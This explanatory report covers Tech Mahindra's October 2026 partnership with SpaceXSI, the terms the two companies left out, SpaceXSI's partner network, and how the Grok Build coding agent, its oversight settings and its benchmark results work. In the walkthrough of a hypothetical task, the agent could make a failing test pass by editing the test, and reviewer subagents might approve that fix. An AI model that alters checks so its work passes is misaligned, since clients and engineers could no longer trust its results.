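# Tech Mahindra's partnership with SpaceXSI to use the Grok Build coding agent

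## The October 2026 announcement and the two companies

On 22 October 2026 Tech Mahindra, an Indian IT services company, announced a partnership with SpaceXSI, the artificial intelligence division of the rocket maker SpaceX. Tech Mahindra plans to use Grok Build, a coding agent that SpaceXSI released in May, to write software for its clients and modernize their old systems. The companies will also look for customers together. They did not disclose the price, duration or any clients' names, so an assessment of the deal has to start from the announcement's wording and the position of the two businesses.

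An IT services company builds, runs and maintains software for other organizations, usually under contracts that last several years. It mainly sells its engineers' working time. A bank that wants a new payments app, or a phone operator that needs its billing system kept running at night, can hire such a company instead of recruiting programmers itself.

A coding agent is a program in which an AI model reads files, edits code and runs commands in repeated steps to finish a software task. With an ordinary chatbot, the programmer has to copy the code into the project, run it and go back to the chatbot if it fails. A coding agent runs the code and fixes errors itself, continuing until the task is finished or it needs a decision from a person.

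Those files normally sit in a repository, which holds a project's files and a record of every change to them. The record lets a team see who changed a line and when, and undo mistakes. A large client's repository may hold decades of business rules that nobody has written down anywhere else.

A legacy system is old software that an organization still depends on but finds hard or costly to change. A billing program, for example, may send correct bills every month and still be a burden, because few people understand it and any change might break something else. Modernization means moving such a system to newer code, platforms or designs while keeping the behaviour the business needs.

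### What Tech Mahindra announced

Tech Mahindra said in a statement reported by the Indian news site Rediff that it will use Grok Build in its engineering transformation and application modernization services. It aims to shorten development cycles, make developers more productive and deliver good software sooner. Tech Mahindra contributes its engineers and consultants, and SpaceXSI contributes the development platform. The two companies also plan "joint go-to-market initiatives", "enablement programmes", joint work with customers and industry-specific solutions.

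A "joint go-to-market initiative" means that the two companies approach prospective clients together or with common sales material. "Enablement" means training and certification. An "industry-specific solution" is a product or ready-made method for one kind of client, such as a set way of converting phone operators' order systems. Tech Mahindra named no such solution, so for now the phrase describes an intention.

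The sectors on the list are technology, telecommunications, banking, financial services, manufacturing, healthcare and retail. These make up most of Tech Mahindra's existing business, so the list gives little indication of where the work will begin. The executive the company chose to speak for the deal, Sumit Kumar Popli, is president of its technology, media and entertainment business, one of several units. That is a slightly better clue, though a weak one.

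Popli described the purpose as a move away from isolated AI experiments. According to Popli, clients now want AI throughout the life of a piece of software, from design through coding and testing to maintenance. Popli said Tech Mahindra wants to help them do this at scale while keeping the "governance, security, and quality required for mission-critical applications". Meeting those requirements, so that a bank would trust the code with its accounts, is harder than getting an agent to produce code quickly. The announcement offers no evidence yet that the partnership can meet them, and it reports no pilot project or measured result.

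Some of the coverage contains errors. A Reuters item carried by the Singapore broadcaster CNA calls Grok Build a chatbot. At the launch, Engadget's *xAI introduces its coding agent called Grok Build* quoted SpaceXSI's own description of it as a "coding agent and CLI". A CLI, or command-line interface, is a program that developers operate by typing commands. The mistake may have arisen because SpaceXSI also uses the name Grok Build for a tool that builds and publishes web apps from a chat. Rediff describes the product correctly but calls SpaceXSI an "AI coding platform", when it is a division of SpaceX with many other products. Tech Mahindra's partner is also not Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service.

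CNA adds that Tech Mahindra has similar agreements with Microsoft and for Google's Gemini models, and that this is the first time a major Indian IT company has worked with SpaceX's AI division.

### Tech Mahindra

Tech Mahindra is based in Pune, in western India, and CNA ranks it fifth among the country's IT companies. Aryan's *Tech Mahindra Q2 profit rises 32.7% to ₹1,586 crore; revenue up 15.6%* reports that it had 152,206 employees at the end of September 2026, after adding 5,446 during the quarter. Its active clients rose from 907 to 932 over the same quarter, according to Financial Express' *TechM profit rises 8.3% to Rs 1,586 crore*.

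Tech Mahindra gets the largest share of its revenue, 33.5%, from communications companies. Manufacturing contributes 18.2%, and banking, financial services and insurance 16.4%. The Americas account for 48.5% of revenue.

Tech Mahindra published its latest results on 15 October, a week before the SpaceXSI announcement. They cover July to September 2026, the second quarter of the financial year ending in March 2027. CNA's *India's Tech Mahindra maintains fiscal 2027 margin target* reports revenue of 161.80 billion rupees ($1.70 billion), up 15.6% on a year earlier. Much of that rise came from changes in exchange rates, without which revenue grew 7.2%. Profit rose 32.7% to 15.86 billion rupees, less than analysts had expected.

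New contracts came to $1.02 billion, about 25% more than a year earlier, and have now exceeded $1 billion for four quarters in a row. Revenue rose 9.5% over the year in communications and 4.6% in banking and financial services. Manufacturing revenue grew 7% over the year but fell 3.9% from the previous quarter, as Financial Express noted.

For several years Tech Mahindra focused mainly on profitability. It set a target of a 15% operating margin, and chief executive Mohit Joshi told reporters that it was about 20 basis points (0.2 percentage points) short. According to CNA, Joshi now puts more weight on growth.

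Clients who know that AI speeds up programming ask for more work for the same money. The company also expects AI to bring new business in modernization, data and new applications, and said that this was offsetting the pressure. Joshi said that almost all of its large deals now include some AI component. That is a loose measure, because the component can be central to the contract or a minor part of it. Tech Mahindra plans to report AI-related revenue in defined categories from the second half of the financial year, which began in October. If the categories are narrow enough, they may give outsiders their first figures on the kind of work that the SpaceXSI deal is supposed to bring in.

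### SpaceXSI

The other partner has had three names in 2026, and articles about its products use all of them. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 as xAI, and it makes the Grok language models. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, bought it on 2 February 2026. The figure in the headline of Gerut (2026), *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, is the combined value of the two companies, not the price of xAI. *xAI Blasts Off* explains that the purchase was an exchange of shares and that its terms were not public at the time.

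In early May, Musk said that xAI would stop being a separate company and that its products would carry the name SpaceXAI, according to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Merges xAI Into SpaceX to Create New ‘SpaceXAI’ Brand* (2026). The change became formal on 6 July, the date of the post reproduced in Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). Grok Build came out between those dates, so the launch coverage credits it to xAI.

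The third name had a political origin. In September President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the American government would replace "artificial" with "super" in its documents when referring to artificial intelligence. On 4 October a user of X asked Musk about renaming SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, and Musk answered, "Yes, we will make that change." Khaleej Times' *Musk renames SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI after Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ push* (2026) noted that Musk gave no date. By 11 October the division's official account showed the new name, which stands for SpaceX Super Intelligence, according to a Russian report, iXBT's *Теперь не SpaceXAI, а SpaceX Super Intelligence. Разработчиков Grok переименовали* (2026). The name was less than three weeks old when Tech Mahindra announced its deal, though the organization itself had not changed.

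SpaceXSI entered the market for programming tools late, when Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already held it. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026) described Grok Build, on 14 May, as the company's first coding agent and its initial push into professional coding. It was then an early beta, open only to subscribers who paid $300 a month. The Decoder's *x.AI plays catch-up with Grok Build, its first terminal-based coding agent* described it as similar to those two products.

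SpaceX then tried to catch up by buying Cursor, a popular AI coding assistant from the San Francisco startup Anysphere. In April it had secured the right to either buy Cursor or pay $10 billion to work with it. In June, days after listing its shares on the stock market, SpaceX said it would buy Cursor for $60 billion. The Associated Press' *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) points to a likely motive in Cursor's wide reach among expert software engineers, customers that SpaceX lacked. The deal could also address Cursor's heavy reliance on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with which it competed.

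The purchase took effect on 14 August. The two sides had already released a joint model, Grok 4.5, aimed at coding, finance and legal tasks and priced below competing models, as Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported. An updated Grok 4.6 followed. The same article says that Musk's AI business had until then found few business customers and had gone through a series of job cuts and restructurings. SpaceXSI had acquired coding expertise and a following among individual developers, but large banks and phone operators buy software through long-standing suppliers such as Tech Mahindra.

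Selling AI software is the smaller part of the division's business. SpaceX surprised Wall Street in October by reporting that its AI business had made a profit in the latest quarter. The profit came mainly from renting out computing power at its Memphis data centre, according to 凤凰网's *SpaceX联手英伟达、阿波罗等130家公司推出合作伙伴计划，部署并改进Grok AI系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that the tenants include Anthropic and Google, both AI competitors, and that their rent now makes up more than half of SpaceX's income.

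People inside the company have been less positive about its own models. In August Musk briefly renamed an engineering group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", and in November the division's president, Mike Nicolls, told staff that they were falling behind Anthropic. Both details are from The New York Times, as cited in IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026).

Businesses have begun to pay for Grok products. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told investors in October that Grok Bot, an agent that companies use for sales, marketing, IT and engineering chores, had more than 800,000 weekly paying users, twice as many as a month earlier. Grok Bot is a separate product from Grok Build, so this is not a count of Grok Build users.

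### What the announcement leaves out

Tech Mahindra and SpaceXSI did not disclose what the deal costs or which of them pays the other. Tech Mahindra might buy access for its own engineers, or its clients might buy it on Tech Mahindra's advice, and the two arrangements would affect its profits quite differently. The companies also did not say how long the agreement runs, how many engineers will use Grok Build, which clients have agreed to it, or what targets either side must meet.

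The announcement is compatible with either a small trial or a partnership large enough to change how Tech Mahindra works, depending on the number of users. At the launch price of $300 a month per user, subscriptions for a thousand engineers would cost $300,000 a month. Subscriptions for the entire workforce of 152,206 would cost about $46 million a month, or some 8% of the company's average monthly revenue in the latest quarter. Neither figure is an estimate of actual spending, since large customers seldom pay the list price and many of the company's employees do not write code.

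The same sums look small for SpaceXSI. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic has committed to pay about $3.1 billion a month in rent once SpaceX has delivered all the contracted capacity. Even the improbable upper figure would be about 1.5% of that. If the deal is worth much to SpaceXSI, access to Tech Mahindra's 932 clients is a more likely reason than subscriptions for Tech Mahindra's engineers.

Tech Mahindra promises better productivity and faster delivery but sets no targets. It also gives no baseline, method of measurement or date, so almost any later result could count as a success.

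The companies also did not say whether the partnership is exclusive, but both work with other partners. Tech Mahindra's agreements with Google and Microsoft show that it has not tied itself to one AI supplier. SpaceXSI opened a partner network to consultancies and software companies on the day of the announcement, and Coforge, a smaller Indian competitor of Tech Mahindra, joined on 6 November. According to Reuters' *Coforge joins SpaceX partner network to deploy Grok solutions for clients* (2026), Coforge will build industry-specific products on Grok and offers software modernization among its services, which is close to Tech Mahindra's own plan. Tech Mahindra and SpaceXSI could still have agreed on a narrower form of exclusivity, such as a protected list of clients, but neither has mentioned one.

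No further details of the deal appear to have come out by early December 2026. The closest related news is that SpaceXSI hired Neha Agarwal, who had managed partnerships with IT services companies at Amazon Web Services, to build its global network of consulting partners from Bengaluru. DQ Channels' *Neha Agarwal Joins SpaceX Super Intelligence to build its global partner ecosystem* reports that SpaceXSI has not disclosed the commercial incentives it offers such partners.

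## What being a SpaceXSI partner means

In the software business, a partnership usually links a company that makes a product with a company that sells services around it. Both hope to win work from clients. The services company introduces the product maker to large organizations and provides engineers who can put the product into use there. In return, it gets training, technical support and something new to sell. Tech Mahindra's announcement fits this pattern, with SpaceXSI as the product maker.

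*SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program* (Kovar, 2026), an article in the trade magazine CRN, describes Ahead, a Chicago technology company that also works with SpaceXSI. Scott Blahauvietz, Ahead's vice president of AI sales, said that Ahead could run SpaceXSI's coding assistant on Amazon's cloud, add its own consulting and, for some clients, manage the system afterwards. Ahead sells the work of combining these technologies, all of which other companies make.

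The product maker mostly wants sales. Cursor, the coding startup that SpaceX has since bought, advertised for a *Partnerships Lead, GSIs & SIs* to manage relations with large IT services companies. Cursor would judge that person by the prospective sales that partners contributed to, how much faster deals closed, and how widely clients then used the product. Those are reasonable measures for a sales job, but a partnership could do well on all of them without improving any client's software.

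Tech Mahindra and SpaceXSI have not announced a customer contract, a joint venture or an investment, all of which can look like a partnership from outside. Under a customer contract, one company pays the other for a product. In a joint venture, the two would own a third company together and share its profits and losses. In an investment, one would buy shares in the other. The partnership is also not exclusive, because each company still works with the other's competitors.

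A company can also hold several of these roles at once. According to Asianet Newsable, the chip maker Nvidia is a SpaceXSI partner whose own engineers use Cursor. The asset manager Apollo, another partner, arranged financing for SpaceX's AI computing centres and tested Grok early. Cursor announced a "partnership" with SpaceX's AI division in April, and in August it described that announcement as the start of its acquisition by SpaceX (Cursor, 2026). The word "partner" is therefore a poor guide to how closely two companies are tied.

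### The SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network

SpaceXSI's partner network opened on the day of Tech Mahindra's announcement. *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (SpaceXSI, 2026) describes two categories of member. Transformation Partners are consultancies and IT services companies that deploy Grok products inside client organizations. Marketplace Partners write plugins and other software that connect Grok to a client's existing tools, such as databases or messaging systems. SpaceXSI offers both groups training, tools and support.

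Kovar reports that each category has three tiers, though Asianet Newsable calls the categories themselves "tiers". A Transformation Partner's tier depends on its experience and its success with customers. Blahauvietz added that SpaceXSI considers a partner's capability, its engineers and some customer figures. SpaceX did not respond when CRN asked for details of the programme, so clients cannot easily tell how much a given tier proves. Anthropic, by contrast, publishes the requirements for its partner tiers and helps customers find qualified companies, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Updates Partner Program As Enterprise AI Adoption Grows* (2026).

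SpaceXSI also runs an accreditation scheme for forward-deployed engineers, who work inside a client's organization to put a vendor's product into use. Such an engineer might sit with a bank's payments team, find out which of its jobs suit a coding agent, connect the agent to the team's repository and stay until the team can use it alone. The partners employ these engineers and SpaceXSI trains them. This lets SpaceXSI reach many more clients than its own staff could visit, but gives it less control over the quality of the work.

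More than 130 companies took part in the network's early-access phase, and SpaceXSI says it has trained engineers at more than 30 organizations. It has not said how many engineers it has trained, and an organization with one trained engineer would count as much as one with hundreds. "Trained" may also mean less than "accredited". These figures suggest that about a quarter of the members have trained staff. The share among consultancies is probably higher, because the 130 include plugin makers, who have less need for such engineers. SpaceXSI has not published how many of each there are.

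DQ Channels reported that, as of December, SpaceXSI had not said which industries or kinds of partner its programme would prioritise, or how it would recruit and train partners.

Kovar lists Tech Mahindra as a participant in the network, alongside the software engineering company EPAM Systems and the Japanese IT services company NTT Data, but neither Tech Mahindra nor SpaceXSI appears to have stated its category or tier. Its planned work matches the definition of a Transformation Partner, so that is its most likely category. Rediff's *Tech Mahindra And SpaceXSI Join Forces For AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), which relays Tech Mahindra's statement at some length, does not mention the network. Kovar's mention of Tech Mahindra links to a CRN Asia report on the same announcement, so the listing may be based only on Tech Mahindra's own statement.

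Other members have also had to describe their own status. The company zeb announced on 22 October that it was a "Launch Partner" and would use its deployment software, Substrate, to bring SpaceXSI's products to clients. EconoTimes' *zeb Says It Joined SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026) checked this against SpaceXSI's launch page, which profiled Bain & Company, Databricks, Nvidia and Snowflake but not zeb. The page did not profile Tech Mahindra either. SpaceXSI did not present the profiles as a complete list, so zeb's statement may well be true. Without a full public list, clients would have to ask SpaceXSI whether a supplier belongs to the network.

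### How the network grew out of Cursor's

Much of the programme seems to have come from Cursor, a startup that SpaceX bought. Ahead entered the new network because it was already a Cursor partner. Blahauvietz told CRN that SpaceX's AI division had not had a very mature partner programme, and that much of what it has done since reflects what Cursor brought.

The staff and the timing support this view, though it is one partner's opinion. On 30 July 2026, two weeks before the purchase took effect, Cursor launched a group of six Benchmark Partners: Amazon Web Services, BCG, Databricks, McKinsey, Nvidia and Snowflake. BCG and McKinsey were to help clients reorganize their engineering teams. Databricks and Snowflake were to give coding agents controlled access to company data, while Amazon and Nvidia provided the computing. The six planned to develop new resources together, including forward-deployed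 engineers, over the following year.

In Cursor's post *Introducing Cursor Benchmark Partners*, Toni Adams called the group a first step and promised news of a wider "Cursor Partner Network" later in the year. No network seems to have followed under that name. SpaceXSI instead launched its own network in October, with a "transformation" category and a scheme for forward-deployed engineers. Adams now heads partnerships at SpaceXSI. According to Kovar, a LinkedIn profile suggests that the new programme is led by Ashley Hickey, who ran Cursor's sales through North American partners.

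The two groups also share members, including Databricks, Nvidia and Snowflake, although companies of that size have many AI partners and might have joined anyway. NTT Data is a better example. Davison (2026), in *NTT Data and Cursor in strategic alliance*, reported in June that NTT Data would work with Cursor to change how it designs, builds and modernizes software. By October NTT Data was in SpaceXSI's network.

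SpaceX's AI division had also begun to sign partners directly. By early September it had chosen the consultancy Fabric Group as one of its first regional partners, according to Space Connect, an Australian trade site. A representative of the division said individual developers in the region had already adopted its tools and it now wanted to reach larger organizations. Cursor's list was therefore probably not the only route to becoming a partner, and public sources don't show which route Tech Mahindra took.

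The network now promotes two coding products, Grok Build and Cursor, and Tech Mahindra chose to name Grok Build. The engineering company TO THE NEW (2026), which became a Transformation Partner in November, built its deal around Cursor and does not mention Grok Build. The company will look for suitable uses of AI in its clients' engineering teams, assess them and help the teams adopt Cursor in their daily work. Blahauvietz expects SpaceXSI to integrate Cursor and Grok more tightly. If it does, Tech Mahindra may have to retrain engineers or rework methods it has just built around Grok Build.

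Kovar also interviewed Kelly Yeh, president of Phalanx Technology Group, a Virginia company that had not yet joined but intended to approach SpaceX. Phalanx mainly sells Microsoft products, and Yeh wants to keep several AI suppliers available until the winners become clear. Yeh said some clients do not want to deal with Anthropic, Microsoft or Google. Blahauvietz said nearly every large organization is evaluating several suppliers because a new model can overtake the others at any time. A services company can therefore join a programme to keep its options open with little commitment, without having decided that the product is the best. Tech Mahindra's announcement fits that motive.

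Yeh's main concern was how to keep a client's proprietary data from leaking, which Yeh called "the number one thing I hear from every client". The article contains no answer from SpaceX. Snowflake has offered a partial answer. Asianet Newsable quotes its senior vice president of engineering, Vivek Raghunathan, as saying that Snowflake makes an agent's actions follow a company's rules and leaves an audit trail. Such controls limit what an agent can do with data inside the company, but they do not govern what happens to code or documents after the agent has sent them to SpaceXSI. A Tech Mahindra client would need to know this before giving Grok Build access to a repository, and membership of the network does not provide that information.

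### Whether Tech Mahindra was the first

The claim that Tech Mahindra was first comes from Reuters. CNA's *India's Tech Mahindra partners with SpaceXSI for AI-powered software development*, which carries the Reuters item, describes the deal as "the first time an Indian IT major is collaborating" with SpaceX's AI division. Rediff's account of the company's statement does not include the claim. "Major" has no exact definition, but in India it usually refers to the few largest IT services companies. The claim also covers less than nine months, since SpaceX had no AI division until it bought xAI in February 2026.

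The claim has no known counterexample when read this narrowly. Coforge joined only on 6 November, and TO THE NEW followed a week later. TO THE NEW has offices in India but is headquartered in Singapore, and with about 2,200 engineers it is too small to be called a "major".

It would be hard to defend the broader claim that no Indian company of any size had worked with the division before. More than 130 companies had joined the early-access phase before 22 October, and SpaceXSI has not published all their names. India has so many IT services companies that it would be surprising if none of them had joined.

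Cursor's older agreements complicate the question further. R Systems, an IT services company with many of its engineers in India, announced a partnership with Cursor in July 2025, more than a year before SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor. If that agreement was still running when the purchase closed, R Systems became a partner of a SpaceX company without signing anything new. R Systems is also too small to count as a major, but a larger Indian company with a Cursor agreement would have become a partner the same way before Tech Mahindra did. The Reuters item does not mention Cursor, so it is unclear whether its reporters considered this.

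"First" therefore probably means that Tech Mahindra was the first large Indian IT company to announce a direct deal with the division. It was about two weeks ahead of Coforge, and nothing in the announcement suggests that it received better terms for being first.

### Tech Mahindra's and Coforge's commitments

Coforge described its role more precisely, telling Reuters that it had joined as a Transformation Partner and would deploy Grok through Momentuum Blue, a unit that places teams of engineers and AI agents inside client organizations. Business Today adds that the teams will combine senior and junior forward-deployed engineers, and that Coforge will hold them accountable for business results against agreed benchmarks. The deal covers all Grok products, including Grok Build, the business agent Grok Bot, and tools for voice and images. Like Tech Mahindra, Coforge did not disclose financial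 terms.

| | Tech Mahindra | Coforge | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role in the network | No stated category or tier | Transformation Partner, no stated tier | The category, if SpaceXSI confirms it |
| Product | Grok Build | The whole Grok range | Which products later client announcements mention |
| Who does the work | Its existing engineering and modernization services | Momentuum Blue teams inside client organizations | The number of accredited engineers, if either company releases it |
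| Industry-specific products | Planned, none named | Planned, none named | Whether any go on sale |
| Results | Faster development and better productivity, no targets | Business results against agreed benchmarks | Very little unless a client publishes its results |

Coforge's promise on results is the stronger of the two, because the client can hold Coforge to a benchmark. The promise's value depends on how demanding the benchmark is and what Coforge owes the client if it falls short, and Coforge has explained neither. A target such as "cut the average time to fix a fault from ten days to five" would measure an improvement in the client's work, while "deploy Grok to 500 employees" would measure only whether people received the software. Either target would be in a private contract, so outsiders could not tell which kind Coforge had accepted.

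Tech Mahindra's promises are vaguer, but outsiders can still track some of them. An industry-specific product has to appear in a catalogue or a sales presentation before anyone can buy it, and joint marketing produces visible results such as events and shared customer stories. Outsiders could check the "enablement programmes" if Tech Mahindra said how many of its engineers had completed SpaceXSI's training. This evidence would show that the partnership was active, though not that the work had gone well.

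A public statement from a client would be better evidence. In R Systems' announcement on Business Wire, Mike Rivers, chief technology officer of the payments company Spreedly, said that R Systems' engineers had used Cursor on a migration with a tight schedule and had produced far more than expected. Rivers gave no figures, and companies choose which testimonials to publish. Even so, a prospective customer could call Spreedly and ask about the migration. Neither Tech Mahindra nor Coforge named a client when it announced its deal.

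## How the Grok Build coding agent works

Grok Build combines an AI model with a program called a harness. The model cannot open a file or run a test by itself, so it writes a request. The harness performs the action and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model reads before it answers. The cycle repeats with the model's next request. Developers normally run Grok Build in a terminal, a window where they type commands. SpaceXSI's documentation still uses the division's older names, xAI and SpaceXAI.

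### One task, step by step

Suppose a phone company wants to record each customer's preferred language. An engineer has to add a field to the customer record and fix whatever breaks. The record feeds a sign-up form, the printed bills and a file the company sends to a debt collector every night.

The engineer opens a terminal in the project's folder, starts Grok Build and describes the change. The agent reads the project's instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md, where teams keep notes such as the command that runs the tests or the folders nobody may edit. According to xAI, an existing AGENTS.md works without further setup. The agent then searches the code for the customer record and reads the files that mention it.

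The change touches several parts of the system, so the engineer may want to see a plan first. In plan mode, the agent explores the code and drafts a plan before it edits anything. xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends this for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, and advises skipping it for renames and obvious bug fixes. The agent can also enter plan mode on its own if a task looks ambiguous. Here the plan might list a database change, edits to the form and the bills, new tests, and a question about what to store for existing customers.

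The engineer can approve the plan, comment on individual lines, rewrite it or quit. Until approval, the agent's editing tools can change only the plan. xAI acknowledges that other files can still change during this time. The agent may run terminal commands that write to files. The restriction on editing tools also does not cover subagents, the helper sessions that the agent can start, and some types of subagent can edit files if the permission settings allow it. A team that wants to guarantee that no other files change before approval also has to restrict the agent's permissions.

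After approval, the agent makes the edits and shows each one as a diff, a list of the lines it removed and added. xAI's *Modes and Commands* describes a setting that controls how often the agent asks permission. The engineer can have it ask, let an automatic classifier approve actions that look safe, or approve everything in advance.

Next the agent runs the tests, and one fails because the nightly file now has 13 columns and the test expects 12. The harness adds the error message to the context, and the model looks for a fix. It could leave the new field out of the file or change the test to expect 13 columns. Either fix would make the tests pass, but the second might stop the debt collector's software from reading the file. The agent can reliably choose the right fix only if the answer is in the code, the instruction file or the engineer's request. It makes its fix, reruns the tests and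 continues until they pass.

For longer jobs, the engineer can set a goal and leave the agent to work through many rounds. When the work looks finished, a panel of reviewer subagents checks it against the evidence, and the goal counts as complete only if most of them agree. If they find gaps, the agent goes back to work. If it gets stuck on the same gaps, it pauses and shows the engineer what is missing. The engineer can also cap the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the agent uses.

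xAI's example of a good goal names the tests that must pass and the parts of the system that must not change. For the language field, "all tests pass and the nightly file stays the same" would have settled the question of the 13th column. Without that condition the reviewers might approve the wrong repair too, especially if they run on the same model as the agent.

### Features for bigger jobs and outside tools

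A subagent is a separate session that the main agent starts for part of a job. xAI's *Subagents* lists three built-in types: one that can do everything the main agent can, one that only reads and searches, and one that only drafts plans. Each has its own context and returns a summary when it finishes. In the phone company's task, one subagent could trace the field through the billing code while another studied the sign-up form.

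Two agents editing the same files at once could overwrite each other's work, so Grok Build can give each subagent its own worktree, a separate working copy of the same repository. One subagent changes the form in its copy, another changes the bills in its own, and someone merges the results afterwards. The merge can still fail if both changed the same line, but neither edit is lost without anyone noticing.

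Grok Build can also run unattended, which its documentation calls headless use. A script starts the agent with a written request and collects the output. If the phone company kept a separate repository for each of 40 regional brands, a script could have the agent add the same language field to all of them overnight.

This speed comes with less supervision. For unattended runs, TanStack's *Grok Build*, a guide for developers who build the agent into their own programs, describes settings that approve every action and turn off plan mode, because waiting for approval would block the run. TanStack also requires a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. E2B, which provides such sandboxes, says they protect the host machine and its files but can reach the open internet by default. A team that wants to keep the code inside the sandbox has to block outgoing traffic separately.

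The team can set up hooks, which are commands that run automatically at fixed points in the agent's work, such as before it changes a file. One hook could reject any edit to the code that writes the nightly file. Hooks and rules that forbid particular actions still apply when the engineer has approved everything in advance, so they can protect the most sensitive code during an unattended run.

Two open standards connect Grok Build to other software. Through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the agent can use outside tools and data, such as the phone company's ticket requesting the language field, or the structure of a test database. The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) lets another program run the agent, so an engineer who dislikes the terminal could work with Grok Build from a code editor.

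SpaceXSI added more features on 30 November. Agents can now open a desktop application and check whether a change displays correctly, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). In the example, an agent could open the sign-up form and check that the language menu fits. IT之家's *马斯克 AI 版图扩容*, a Chinese article on the same release, describes workflows that split a task among hundreds of agents, check the results and combine them in a report. It also mentions a memory that carries information over to later sessions.

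### The products called Grok Build

When Tech Mahindra announced its deal in October, "Grok Build" was the name of both the terminal agent and a chat tool that makes web apps from a typed description. GadgetBond's *Grok Build is now on every plan, web and mobile* (2026) reported in August that SpaceXSI had opened the chat tool to all users on the web, iPhones and Android phones. The chat tool suits someone who wants a small new app and has no code yet. Tech Mahindra almost certainly meant the terminal agent, because its plans mostly involve code that clients already have.

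Cursor was then still a separate product, a desktop code editor with built-in agents. On 30 November SpaceXSI renamed it Grok Build too. ITmedia's *SpaceX傘下のAIコーディングツール「Cursor」が「Grok Build」に刷新* (2026) explains that Cursor became the Grok Build desktop app and the terminal agent became Grok Build TUI (terminal user interface). The terminal agent looks the same but now runs on Cursor's harness.

This is the closer integration that Blahauvietz of Ahead had expected, and it came less than six weeks after Tech Mahindra's announcement. Engineers who already knew the terminal agent probably have little to relearn or rebuild, since the interface is the same and SpaceX says existing command-line automations will keep working. However, the harness determines what the model reads and how its requests are carried out, so the same instruction may now produce different work. Any tests of Grok Build that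 Tech Mahindra ran on a client's code before 30 November would be worth repeating.

The change also makes the name "Grok Build" less informative. If a supplier promises to use Grok Build, the client should ask whether the supplier means the desktop app or the terminal agent, and which company's model it will use.

Grok Bot, the agent for office chores, remains a separate product. According to Engadget's *SpaceXAI Grok Bot availability just keeps growing*, each Bot has its own cloud computer with a browser, files and a terminal, and keeps working after the user's machine is off. A Bot can also reproduce a software bug, so it overlaps a little with Grok Build, but Tech Mahindra did not mention Grok Bot.

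### From the May beta to the open-source release

Grok Build 0.1 was the first model in Grok Build after the beta opened in May. The independent tester Artificial Analysis gave the June version 40 points on its index of general ability, against an average of 29 for comparable models. The model was also wordy, producing 130 million tokens during the tests against an average of 93 million, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok Build 0.1 0616*.

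SpaceXSI replaced that model quickly. In July it introduced Grok 4.5, its joint model with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). It stopped offering Grok Build 0.1 to outside programs on 19 November, according to Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026), so anyone whose software still called the model had to switch about six months after the first beta. An IT services company that maintains a client's system for several years should expect many such changes and avoid methods that work with only one model.

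On 15 July the division published Grok Build's source code, three days after it stopped storing users' code by default. The developer Simon Willison counted 844,530 lines of code in the programming language Rust, excluding blank lines and comments. Willison (2026) called it "quite a surprising codebase". Amplifying's *Grok Build* lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which allows anyone to use, change and redistribute the code, including in commercial products.

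The release covers the harness, including the agent loop, the tools for reading and editing files and running commands, the terminal interface, and the system for adding extensions such as hooks and MCP connections, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026). A bank's security team could read this code to find out what the program puts into the model's context, and could compile its own copy instead of trusting a prebuilt one.

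The release does not include the Grok models. In the ordinary setup, the harness runs on the engineer's computer and the model runs in a data centre, so the harness has to send any file the model needs to read to the data centre. The published code also allows a fully local setup, in which the harness sends its requests to a model on the organization's own hardware. xAI's *Grok Build*, the documentation's introductory page, shows that this takes a few lines in a settings file. The organization also needs a model it is free to run there. Grok 4.7, SpaceXSI's newest released model, is available only as a hosted service, so a client who insists on keeping everything in-house would use Grok Build with a model other than Grok.

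The code published in July is for the harness Grok Build used before it switched to Cursor's in November. Reports on the switch do not mention whether SpaceXSI has published the new harness. A security team that reviewed the July code should check how much of it the current product still uses.

### Models and benchmark results

Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) says the model is larger than Grok 4.6, released in August, and was trained longer on harder tasks, many of which take hours to complete. The post compares it with leading OpenAI and Anthropic models on three coding benchmarks.

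| Model | Price per million tokens read / written | CursorBench 4.0 | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | $2 / $6 | 46.3% | 71.0% | 38.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | $2 / $6 | 40.4% | 65.2% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | $4 / $20 | 41.7% | 72.7% | 37.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | $10 / $50 | 51.8% | 70.0% | 57.9% |

The three strongest models are within three points of each other on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. The gap is much wider on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on jobs that take hours in a terminal. Grok 4.7 nearly doubled its predecessor's score there but was about 20 points behind Fable 5.1. Tech Mahindra wants the agent for similar work, so this is probably the most relevant of the three results. CursorBench deserves a little less weight as a comparison between competitors because it comes from Cursor, which SpaceX owns.

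Grok 4.7's main advantage is its price. At list prices, without discounts for repeated text, a task that requires reading two million tokens and writing 50,000 would cost $4.30 with Grok 4.7 and $22.50 with Fable 5.1. Grok 4.7 is the better buy if it finishes the task, but if it fails, an hour of repairs by an engineer would use up the $18 saving.

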